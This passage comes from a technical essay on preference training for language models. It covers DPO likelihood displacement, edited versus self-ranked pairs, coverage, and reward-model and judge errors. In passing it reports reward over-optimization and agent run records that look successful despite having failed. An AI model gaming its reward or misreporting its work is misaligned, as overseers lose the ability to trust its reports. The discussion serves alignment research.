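The restaurant correction shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives "3" a probability of 0.1 and "2" a probability of 0.7, and again let only the last layer learn. A step of size $\varepsilon$ raises the log-probability of "3" by $(1-0.1+0.7)\varepsilon=1.6\varepsilon$. The next word is "out" in both answers. Suppose it has a probability of 0.9 after "3" and 0.7 after "2", with only one alternative. DPO pushes "out" up in the first context and down in the second, in proportion to $1-p$, or 0.1 and 0.3. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, these pushes act on the same parameters. The downward push is larger,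 so the log-probability of "out" falls by $0.04\varepsilon$ in the chosen answer and by $0.12\varepsilon$ in the rejected one.

Forty such words after the correction would cancel the gain from "3", and with more than forty the whole answer would become less likely. If "out" were less likely after "3" than after "2", the effect would reverse and both probabilities would rise. The example is simplified because it treats each position separately, but it shows that an answer can become less likely while the right number in it becomes more likely. The log-probability of a whole answer is therefore a poor guide to whether the model has learned a correction.

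Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found a worse case in *Unintentional Unalignment*, in which the chosen token becomes less likely. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more likely. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

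Their explanation relies on the part of the network that the last-layer calculation held fixed. The model turns the text so far into a hidden vector and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector, $W$. A DPO step moves the hidden vector along $W_{\text{chosen}}-W_{\text{rejected}}$, which raises the score of any token whose vector points the same way. As a made-up example in two dimensions, let the chosen token "No" be $(-2,1)$, the rejected token "Never" be $(-3,0)$, and a third token, "Yes", be $(2,1)$. The step direction is then $(1,1)$, and its inner products are $-1$ with "No", $-3$ with "Never" and $3$ with "Yes". The step lowers the score of "No" less than that of "Never", but it raises the score of "Yes". If the starting probabilities are 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", the probability of "No" immediately begins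 to fall.

The subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, and what remains may have little to do with the meaning of "No". A correction from "2" to "3" also swaps similar tokens, so in principle the step could favor "4". The one-word experiments don't show whether this happens with real corrections.

### Which pairs are most at risk

Small edit distance turns out to be an unreliable warning sign. Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by several measures of similarity and trained on 512 at a time. Edit distance did not predict which groups would lose probability. A score based on hidden vectors put the groups in exactly the right order. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers, the score, called CHES, is

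$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2.$$

High scores are associated with large falls in the chosen answer's probability. For a light edit, $S_w$ and $S_l$ are nearly equal, so the score is close to zero. A pair with a much longer rejected answer can score far higher, because nearly all the inner products between hidden vectors are positive. By this measure, lightly edited pairs are not the ones most at risk of a large fall.

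Razin and colleagues also use a length-adjusted version of the score, which is less reassuring. If the averaged vectors of the two answers have the same magnitude, the adjusted score can't exceed zero, and two identical answers reach that maximum, so light edits would rank among the riskiest pairs. However, neither version was designed for edits, since neither accounts for the fact that everything before the first changed token cancels exactly.

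The clearest harm in their paper came from self-ranked pairs. They sampled two answers to each unsafe request from the model and trained it to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Likelihood displacement is therefore a reason to avoid pairs that differ too little in the respect that matters, whoever wrote them, rather than a reason to prefer a model's own samples to corrections in general.

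The effect also appears outside the training set. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO sharply lowered the likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers in test data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a more hopeful rule, that a training step raises an answer's probability if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model implies. A correction that always beats its draft would meet this condition at the start of training, when the implied chance is one half. But "No" also always beat "Never", and its probability still fell, so the rule can't hold in general when answers share parameters.

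### Making corrections easier to learn

OPA-DPO's remedy is supervised training on the corrections before DPO. If this raises a corrected token's probability from 0.001 to 0.2, DPO only needs to raise its log-probability by another 0.9 to reach 0.5, and the gradient factor starts again at one half. When Yang and colleagues left out this stage, the hallucination rate roughly doubled. The stage works by resetting the KL penalty, which lets the model move further from the original. In the 7B model, the full method ended up almost ten times as far from the original model as DPO alone did. Supervised training also teaches the model to imitate the whole corrected answer, including any mistakes or habits the corrector added.

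Supervised training on self-ranked samples has a limit that corrections can avoid because they are not samples from the model. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that perfect training on the preferred samples gives a win rate over the original model of 0.5 plus twice the variance in the samples' average chance of winning. If half the samples are right and half are wrong, the win rate is 0.625. If every sample contains the same mistake and they are otherwise equally good, training gives no gain.

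Another approach changes the loss. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose two versions of what they call anchored preference optimization (APO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(\hat r_w)-\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l).$$

APO-zero is designed to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It suits chosen answers that are better than what the model usually writes, as good corrections should be. APO-down is designed to make both answers less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected one. It suits chosen answers that are worse than what the model usually writes.

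APO-zero does not prevent displacement at the first step. Each answer's push is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r)(1-\sigma(\hat r))$, which is one quarter for both answers when the rewards are zero, so the first step points in the same direction as DPO's. Later, if the chosen answer's reward has slipped to $-0.2$ and the rejected answer's has dropped to $-3$, APO-zero pushes the chosen answer up about five times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, whereas DPO always weights the two equally. This fits D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' observation that DPO behaves like APO-zero early in training and then more like APO-down. But APO-zero doesn't fix the fading gradient, because its push on a fresh 200-token answer also vanishes once the reward is large.

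Other methods keep DPO and add a term to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. Pal and colleagues' version penalizes the model only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. OPA-DPO adds $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)$. Without this term, the share of the 7B model's answers that ended in endless repetition rose from 0.6% to 6.7%. Razin and colleagues found that adding a supervised term stopped the fall in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Discarding 95% of the data is more practical for sampled pairs than for corrections written by people.

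The model can also write the correction itself. CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fix one marked passage at a time, and they hope that fine-tuning can teach the model such text because the model wrote it. This is plausible for style but less certain for the corrected fact. The model wrote the new passage given the annotator's comment, and the same words may still be improbable given only the user's question. The method also can't supply a fact that isn't in the comment, the source document or the model.

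Training runs by CH-Wang and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence that training on small edits can damage a model. DPO on pairs that differed by a single revision sometimes broke the model completely. They compared four losses on validation data, and APO-down did best for every kind of edited pair. By the reasoning of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, APO-zero should have suited improved answers better. APO-down may have done best because CH-Wang and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on the final rewrites. By the time preference training began, many of the chosen answers, especially the partly revised ones, may have been no better than what the model already wrote.

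### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive test would use questions where the model gets a particular fact wrong in about 999 drafts out of 1,000. For each question, researchers would take a wrong draft and prepare a light correction, a heavy rewrite and a fresh answer, all with the same verified fact. They would also sample thousands of drafts until the model wrote a correct one, which would contain much the same improbable token as the light correction. If the model learned more from this draft than from a light correction of equal probability, then authorship would matter for some reason other than probability.

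The researchers would train on each set with DPO alone, supervised training alone, both in sequence, and APO-zero, tuning the learning rate separately for each. During training, they would record the gradient factor and the log-probabilities of the corrected tokens, separately from those of the surrounding text. The main measure should be how often the model gets the fact right in new samples, including answers to reworded questions. The loss alone would not be an adequate measure, because Zhang and Ranganath show that DPO's loss can improve while the model shifts toward bad answers that are not in the data.

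If Yang and colleagues are right about small edits too, the factor should drop sharply while the corrected tokens are still rare. The calculation above predicts that the factor will stay above about 0.2 for a one-token correction, and that learning will stall only on fresh answers and heavier rewrites. If displacement is the main obstacle, the factor will fall because the wrong tokens lose probability, but the corrected tokens will lose some too, and the model will shift to sampling an answer that is in neither half of the pair.

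## Which source reaches the model's real errors

A preference pair can correct a mistake only if the rejected answer makes it and the chosen answer gets the same point right. The model wrote the rejected answer in both self-ranked and corrected pairs, so both can show mistakes it really makes. With ranking, the right answer must already be among the model's samples, while a corrector can supply one that isn't.

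### Why planted errors teach little

Pairs made by inserting an error into a good answer often don't contain any mistake the model really makes. Yang and colleagues point out that training on them makes the good answer more likely but doesn't identify the model's own hallucinations or do much to suppress them. Suppose the model usually writes "2 out of 5" about the restaurant table, and someone creates a rejected answer by changing "Paris" to "Rome" in the last sentence of a correct one. Both answers give the correct count, "3 out of 5", so the count cancels in the loss, and the pair teaches the model to avoid "Rome", which it wouldn't have written.

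A planted error helps more when it is in the place where the model goes wrong. Suppose the correct answer is "3 out of 5", the model says "2 out of 5", and the planted rejected answer says "4 out of 5". If only the last layer learns, a DPO step raises the logit of "3" and lowers that of "4". This improves the odds of "3" against "2", but only half as much as a step of the same size on the real correction, which also lowers "2". So planted errors have some value if their author knows where the model goes wrong, but the author could then use the model's own mistake instead.

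In *Beyond Step Pruning*, Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) get rejected steps in mathematics from the model instead of inventing mistakes. They show the model the opening steps of a worked solution and ask for the next one. The model's step becomes the rejected answer, and the solution's own step becomes the chosen one. They used problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed in all eight attempts. Training on every step raised the model's average over six benchmarks from 48.6% to 53.7%, compared with 52.5% for pairing whole worked solutions with the model's wrong ones. However, the model might never have reached the opening steps unaided, and nobody checks that the rejected steps are wrong.

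### When ranking has something to teach

If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $N$ samples include at least one right and one wrong answer with probability

$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N.$$

| Chance that one sample is right | 5 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 6% |

Going from 5 to 64 samples per prompt almost always produces a right answer when the model gets the prompt right one time in ten, but most prompts it gets right one time in a thousand still yield none. Even $1/p$ samples, where $p$ is the chance that a single sample is right, leave about a 37% chance of finding no right answer. *QuestA* (2025) similarly proves that reinforcement learning with a total number of samples on the order of $1/p$ has a constant probability of never updating the model.

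The formula gives the same values for $p=0.99$ as for $p=0.01$, so ranking also misses rare mistakes. Correction does no better with these, because a corrector who reads one draft per prompt sees a 1% mistake in one draft out of 100 on average, whereas a set of five samples includes it about 5% of the time.

Average accuracy is a poor predictor of how many pairs ranking will yield. A model that is right half the time might answer half the prompts correctly every time and the other half never, so no prompt would have both a right and a wrong answer. In general, the more prompts differ in difficulty, the lower the yield for a given average. Zhao and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question in an existing set of mathematics training data, and at least half the answers were right for 75.6% of the questions. They conclude that self-sampling biases the data toward easy problems. By the formula,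 self-sampling should lose very easy and very hard problems equally, but losing the easy ones matters less because the model hardly needs training on them.

A set of long answers can include both right and wrong versions of a fact without yielding a preference pair that favors the right one. Suppose the model gets one fact right in 10% of its answers, and the ranker ranks answers by other qualities. The best and worst answers then differ on that fact only $2\times0.1\times0.9=18\%$ of the time, and in half of those cases the answer ranked best has the wrong version. Only 9% of the pairs favor the right version, although 41% of the five-sample sets contain it.

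If every sample makes the same mistake, the ranker may well give them all low scores for it. But the label doesn't record those scores, so no pair of these samples can correct the mistake. Yang and colleagues think this is why ranking the model's own image descriptions takes so much data and several rounds of training.

Using the scores directly doesn't help either. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning, scores a group of samples and subtracts the group's average from each score. If all the samples fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that the learning signal is strongest when about half the samples succeed.

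### What a corrector leaves in place

A corrector can fix a mistake that appears in every sample, but only after noticing it. An unnoticed false statement remains in both the draft and the correction, and has the same effect as a mistake shared by two samples. Misra and colleagues allow for users who improve a draft only partly, and the model learns nothing about the remaining faults from such edits. If the user changes nothing, the two texts are identical and the DPO gradient is zero, whether the draft was perfect or the user didn't read it.

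Corrections also become less useful as the model changes. If training has already reduced the "2 out of 5" mistake from 70% of drafts to 2%, more corrections of old drafts will do little for the current model, because their rejected answers, much like planted errors, show a mistake it now rarely makes.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied image models, encountered a version of this problem in *InT*. In their method, a model compares its failed solution of a mathematics problem with a reference solution, finds its first mistake and writes a replacement for that step. The model could solve 202 of 235 problems after supervised training on the replacement steps and its own text before them, but 162 when the earlier text was left out of training. They suggest that a model not trained on that text may begin its solutions differently and make other mistakes,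 which the replacement steps don't correct.

External corrections go stale as the model changes, and the remedy is to correct drafts from the current model. DAgger, a method from robotics and other control problems, asks an expert what to do in the situations that the learner's own behavior leads to. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to hints. For each hard question, a model writes a new hint based on the reference solution and a wrong attempt by the current model. Self-ranked data go stale too, but an automatic ranker makes them easier to replace.

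### Coverage

Theorists describe how readily a model produces good answers as its coverage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure it as

$$\mathcal{C}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\mid x)}\right].$$

$\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of best answers to prompt $x$, and $\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\mid x)$ is the chance that a sample is one of them. $\mathcal{C}$ is therefore the average number of samples needed to find a best answer, so a lower value means better coverage. The chance that $N$ samples include no best answer is at most $\mathcal{C}/N$.

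A few very hard prompts can dominate this average. If a sample is right half the time on 99 prompts and once in 10,000 on one more, $\mathcal{C}$ is about 102, although 64 samples per prompt would fail on only about 1% of the prompts. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a measure less sensitive to such extremes, the share of answers from a target distribution that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the target does. This share determines, up to a constant factor, how far the best of about $N$ samples falls short. In their graph reasoning task, the share sometimes rose while the model's overall divergence from the training distribution kept falling, so a better training loss doesn't guarantee better coverage.

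*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO is guaranteed to find the best model only if the reference model gives every possible answer, good or bad, some minimum probability. The bad answers matter because the loss depends only on answers in the data. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and never writes C. A trained model that gives A 60% and B 40% has the same loss as one that gives A 30%, B 20% and C 50%. Reinforcement learning samples from the current model, so its KL penalty would apply to C. Reinforcement learning therefore needs good coverage only of models close to the reference.

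The guarantee is useless for long text, where even typical answers have tiny probabilities. But C is still a problem, and corrections don't solve it, because C appears in neither the draft nor the edited version. Song and colleagues added to DPO a KL penalty computed on the model's own unlabeled samples. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% with DPO alone to 30.7%.

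Coverage also changes during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* argues that it can improve with each fresh batch of samples, whereas pairs from a fixed model remain limited by that model's original coverage. However, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which a basic reinforcement learning method steadily raises the average reward while the best answer becomes exponentially rare.

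A made-up example shows how this can start. Suppose the best answer scores 1 and appears 10% of the time, a decent one scores 0.9 and appears 70% of the time, and a bad one scores 0 and appears 20% of the time. The update to each answer's logit equals its probability times its score minus the average score, 0.73. That is 0.119 for the decent answer and 0.027 for the best one, so the best answer's probability falls at the first step. Huang and colleagues show that repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest version avoids this collapse, including for a method that learns from pairs of the model's own samples and their rewards.

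### Problems the model almost never solves

In the most informative experiment on hard problems, Yang, Bai and colleagues took 334 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts, and sampled 32 more solutions to each from several starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| Its earlier attempt, up to the first mistake | 31 |
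| The same, plus its own correction, made without a reference solution | 47 |
| The same, plus its own correction, made with a reference solution | 80 |
| The same, plus a 30B model's correction, made with a reference solution | 101 |

Correction reached more problems than resampling, but most of its advantage depended on the reference solution. Correcting a single step rarely led to a correct solution. When the model used the reference to correct its own step, only 1.56% of the solutions continued from that correction were right, and even with the larger corrector, 233 problems remained unsolved. In long reasoning, a corrector may have to repair several steps or sample many continuations to get one correct answer.

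They also compared corrections with hints taken from the first third of the reference solution. On 176 problems, hints solved 11, corrections 18 and both together 25. The comparison is biased against hints because 16 attempts with a hint had already failed on each of these problems. But hints from the start of a solution do have a limitation, since more than 60% of first mistakes came after the 50th step.

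They then trained models with each kind of help. The test average below covers four sets of competition problems and leaves out the training problems, which the paper includes in its own average.

| Training | Test average | Hard training problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 29.9% | 23.1% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 21.2% | 19.1% |
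| The model's full rewrites, then reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| One-step corrections, then reinforcement learning | 34.9% | 28.8% |

Every kind of help improved results on the training problems, but only one-step corrections beat plain reinforcement learning on the tests. Training with worked solutions led to worse test results than no training at all. The comparison between one-step corrections and full rewrites is especially useful because the same model wrote both with the same reference solutions to consult, and it favors light edits over heavy ones. The hint results are less comparable because that run used a different set of problems. None of these models trained on preference pairs, so the results show what corrections can reach but not how well DPO would learn from them.

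Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found more sampling surprisingly effective. They also used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on problems it had failed 128 times. Plain reinforcement learning on these problems alone raised the success rate per attempt from 0.6% to 13.6%, and adding the opening of a worked solution as a hint raised it to 15.5%. Supervised training on full worked solutions reached only 2.0%. With about 1,000 easier problems mixed in, plain reinforcement learning reached only 2.2% on the hard ones, while the version with hints still reached 14.0%. They attribute the difference to interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems the model can already solve at the expense of the others. Most preference datasets also mix easy and hard prompts, so outside help may matter more in practice than the results from training on hard problems alone suggest.

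How much help a model needs depends on how often it repeats the same mistake. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) simulated hard problems that shared the same few difficult decisions. Plain reinforcement learning solved 99.1% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones. A method that also used outside rationales solved 99.5% of the hard ones, although it accepted an average of only 7.4 guided answers per run. A few corrections might also work against a recurring reasoning error, but not against thousands of unrelated wrong dates.

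A developer can also reserve help for the prompts that need it. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the model self-written hints only on problems where every attempt has failed. A developer could collect preference data in the same way, ranking samples when a prompt has both right and wrong ones and using external corrections when all of them are wrong.

### Finding the errors a dataset misses

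To find out which errors a dataset misses, the developer first has to find out which errors the model currently makes. One way is to sample a few hundred answers to each of a varied set of prompts and have checkers who know the right answers record each kind of mistake and how often it occurs. For each kind, the developer then counts the pairs in which the rejected answer makes the mistake and the chosen answer gets the point right. If 20% of the model's answers contain a wrong date but only 3 in 10,000 pairs correct one, the dataset misses that error. Counting the pairs in which both answers make the mistake would show how often ranking or correction left it in the chosen answer.

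When a program can check the answers, the share of prompts with no correct sample is an easy first measure. Yang, Bai and colleagues found that, at the start of training on a set of olympiad problems, more than 80% of the groups of samples contained no correct answer. But repeated failures don't prove that the model can't solve a problem. After 128 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), which may explain why further sampling solved 40 of their 334 problems.

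The developer should repeat the sampling after training, because accuracy on the original pairs can be misleading. Zhang and Ranganath note that it ignores how often the model would write either answer. They prove that only a form of win rate, measured on the model's own output, accounts for both how common each answer is and which answers people prefer. A single win rate can still hide a mistake that hasn't changed, so the developer also needs to compare how often each kind of mistake occurs before and after training. If a mistake is just as common after training even though many pairs correct it, collecting more such pairs is unlikely to help, and the training method is the more likely cause.

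## Errors made by rankers and errors made by correctors

Wrong labels or corrections can train a model badly even when the dataset covers the model's real mistakes. A ranker may put the worse answer first, or pick a winner that is itself false. A corrector may overlook a mistake or add a new one. These errors affect training in different ways, and some do much less harm than others.

### How ranking selects for the ranker's mistakes

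A score reflects the quality of an answer plus the ranker's error, so the answer with the highest score is often one that the ranker has overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much this matters when quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed. If both average zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

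$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If a ranker's errors have the same variance as the samples' quality, then on average half of a score's excess over the mean comes from quality and half from error. Such a ranker would order two random samples correctly 75% of the time, slightly more often than DICE's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o.

The highest of five scores is then about 1.64 standard deviations of true quality above the average, but the answer with that score is only 0.82 standard deviations better than the average answer. The table extends the calculation to 64 samples.

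| | 5 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's gain in quality, perfect ranker | 1.16 | 2.34 |
| Winner's gain in quality, this ranker | 0.82 | 1.66 |
| Chance that the lowest-scoring answer is really better than the winner | 8% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the winner is two standard deviations better than average | 8% | 33% |

Drawing more samples almost eliminates pairs in the wrong order, but the chosen answer can still be bad. Suppose an answer has to be two standard deviations better than average to contain no false statements. With 64 samples, the chosen answer would nearly always be better than the rejected one, yet two thirds of the chosen answers would still contain a false statement. Training on such a pair usually helps overall, but it can make the model more likely to repeat the chosen answer's false statements if the rejected answer doesn't share them.

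Heavy-tailed errors, which are usually small but occasionally enormous, are worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, the answers with extremely high scores are on average no better than the rest. In an invented example, a ranker is perfect except on one answer in 100, where a glitch adds a huge random amount to the score. The winner's average gain would be about 1.5 with 30 samples, 1.2 with 64 and almost nothing with 400, because nearly every set of 400 would contain a glitch.

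The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to behave like this. One of them gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. The results of Xiao and colleagues are also reassuring. The top-scoring answer out of 400 worked well as the chosen answer once they stopped using the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. If most of the top scores had been errors, changing the rejected answer should not have helped so much. However, the judge in their evaluation may have shared some of the reward model's biases.

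A shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, is also harmful because it favors the same feature in every pair. If the error in the table came entirely from length, the chosen answer out of five would exceed the rejected one by 1.64 standard deviations in both quality and length, giving DPO an equally strong signal for each.

Rankers can also be biased toward features narrower than length, such as a single construction. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. In 52.8% of 307 cases from the models, the construction was correct but unneeded. For cases like these, three of five reward models scored the original above a version reordered as "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. Both supervised and preference training tended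 to make the construction more common in open models. This is what one would expect if rankers reward the construction and training passes the habit on, though it doesn't prove that those reward models caused the increase.

### Over-optimization

Gao and colleagues made the best-known early measurements of what happens when developers push a reward model too hard. To avoid paying for human labels, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality, and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences. As they selected the best of more and more samples by the smaller model's score, true quality first rose and then fell. The curve was close to

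$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence that selection produces, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is not the one in DPO). Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because under the formula for such errors a higher score always means higher expected quality. Something like a heavy tail or a shared bias must have been present.

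The value of $d$ is 0.9 for five samples, 1.8 for 64 and 3.2 for the 60,000 samples in the largest test. A single round of ranking therefore optimizes fairly weakly against the ranker, though the effect can accumulate over several rounds with the same ranker.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model defining true quality, and varied the amount of data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the two were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%. The same pattern held when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. In the paper's theory, the gain is limited by the logarithm of the amount of data or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, so ranking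 more samples stops helping once the ranker has too little training data to choose more finely among them.

### How accurate current rankers are

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four. The top model reported averaged 84.1% across six areas. It picked correctly on 84.6% of factual questions, 77.6% of mathematics problems and 66.3% of prompts with a precise instruction, such as a ban on the letter "u". The paper also reports that a high score did not guarantee good results in reinforcement learning. Performance could drop considerably when the reward model and the trained model came from different families.

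*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 rankers and found that the strongest general models now make better judges on difficult questions. RewardBench is the older and easier test of ordinary preferences. JudgeBench requires the judge to work out which answer is correct. The last column uses pairs from RM-Bench in which the worse answer is written more elaborately.

| Ranker | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Worse answer more elaborate |
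|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | 90.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 94.0% | 71.1% | 70.6% |
| PairRM | 65.5% | 54.3% | not tested |

Skywork scores as well as GPT-6 Astra on the easy test but far worse on the others. PairRM performs close to chance on JudgeBench. This matters for the older evidence because both *SimPO* and Sun and colleagues used PairRM to rank their answers. Two drafts by one model may also be harder to tell apart than the pairs in these benchmarks, since many of those pairs contain answers by different models.

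Judges do much worse when they have nothing to check an answer against. Li and colleagues asked three judges, including GPT-5.4, whether free-form answers contained hallucinations. The judges' agreement with human labels was between 53.5% and 56.0%, compared with about 69% on summaries, where they could see the source document. Some of this disagreement may come from bad labels. When a person rechecked short factual answers that GPT-6 Astra and a cheaper judge had both apparently misjudged, the evidence did not support 24 of the 26 labels. GPT-6 Astra did not take part in the free-form test, so the strongest judges may do better. But a ranker that identifies false statements little better than chance will choose winners for other reasons, and any false statements in those winners will go into training as part of the better answer.

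Judges also have trouble with failures that look like successes. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges on records of AI systems doing computer tasks. In its hard set, 70% of the runs had failed, often with records that read like completed tasks. On this set, it reports 69.7% accuracy for the best judge and 52% for the average one, compared with 70% for always answering "failed".

Accuracy on pairs can also overstate how well a ranker picks a winner. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave reward models four answers in different styles and a prompt that called for one of them. The best model ordered about 70% of the pairs correctly but chose the right answer only about 49% of the time, because overrating a single rival makes the choice wrong. Judges are also weaker on multimodal tasks. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) reports that frontier judges score 10 to 25 points below human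 agreement on the benchmark MMRB2.

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a group of $n$ is worth from the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The errors of ten open judges had a correlation of 0.206, which made the judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier judges from different companies were 91% to 93% accurate on RewardBench, and their majority vote there was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety comparisons, their vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71%. Voting can remove random errors, but it leaves a bias that most of the judges share.

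### What correctors get wrong

Even skilled people miss many errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The study measured how well reviewers find errors rather than how well they fix them, but correctors have to notice an error before they can deliberately fix it.

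Model critics, by contrast, report bugs that don't exist and complain about trivia, more often in longer critiques. If a corrector acts on a false report, it may replace something true with something false. DPO then teaches the new mistake directly, because the chosen answer contains it and the rejected answer has the correct version. A ranker can't do quite the same damage, because it can only favor a false statement that the model has already written.

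Whether correction helps on balance depends on how good the draft was. Suppose a corrector fixes a share $c$ of the false statements and spoils a share $b$ of the true ones. Correction reduces the number of false statements only if their share in the draft is greater than

$$\frac{b}{b+c}.$$

With $c=0.8$ and $b=0.02$, the threshold is 2.4%. In a draft of 20 statements, two of them false, the corrector would remove 1.6 errors and add 0.36 on average. If 1% of the model's statements were false, the same corrector would remove an average of 0.16 errors per draft and add 0.40. A corrector who improves a weak model's answers can therefore make a strong model's answers worse.

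Good measurements of $b$ are scarce. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' filters did not test whether GPT-4-turbo's revisions were true. Jeong and colleagues estimated how often clinicians made unsupported additions, but they counted notes instead of statements. Developers therefore cannot take a value of $b$ for the formula from either study.

When correctors rewrite needlessly, the model may learn to write like them and gain little from the actual corrections. A ranker can only choose among phrases that the model already uses. If a phrase occurs in 10% of samples and the ranker always prefers it, the best of five will contain it 41% of the time. A corrector with the same preference could put it into every chosen answer in a single round. By Curci and colleagues' formula, a habit found in 60% of corrections and 5% of drafts is enough to identify the chosen answer in 77.5% of pairs, whatever the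 corrections are about.

A developer can check whether corrections have a recognizable style by training a small classifier to tell them from drafts without showing it the prompts. If the classifier succeeds easily, they probably do. McAleese and colleagues ran a similar check on bugs that contractors had inserted into code, and found that small models had difficulty telling the altered code from the original. Human edits can evidently leave few traces, although these contractors were trying to make their changes hard to find.

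### Correcting the strongest models

The developer of the best available model can't ask a stronger one to correct it. The OpenAI experiment suggests that an equally capable model, trained specifically to find faults, can sometimes find its errors instead. CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint as the ChatGPT model in the study, yet it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless". Most of the tasks in that data were not about code, although CriticGPT was trained on code.

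Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them and less often added their own. These human-model teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. Having a model look for bugs and a person check them is sensible for corrections, because a reviewer who would not have found a bug may still be able to confirm it, for example by running the code.

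In Yang, Bai and colleagues' experiment on hard mathematics problems, giving the corrector a reference solution helped more than the later switch to a much larger corrector. Tests, calculators and source documents should help in a similar way, but only with statements they can check. For example, a program that passes its tests may still have a security flaw that no test covers.

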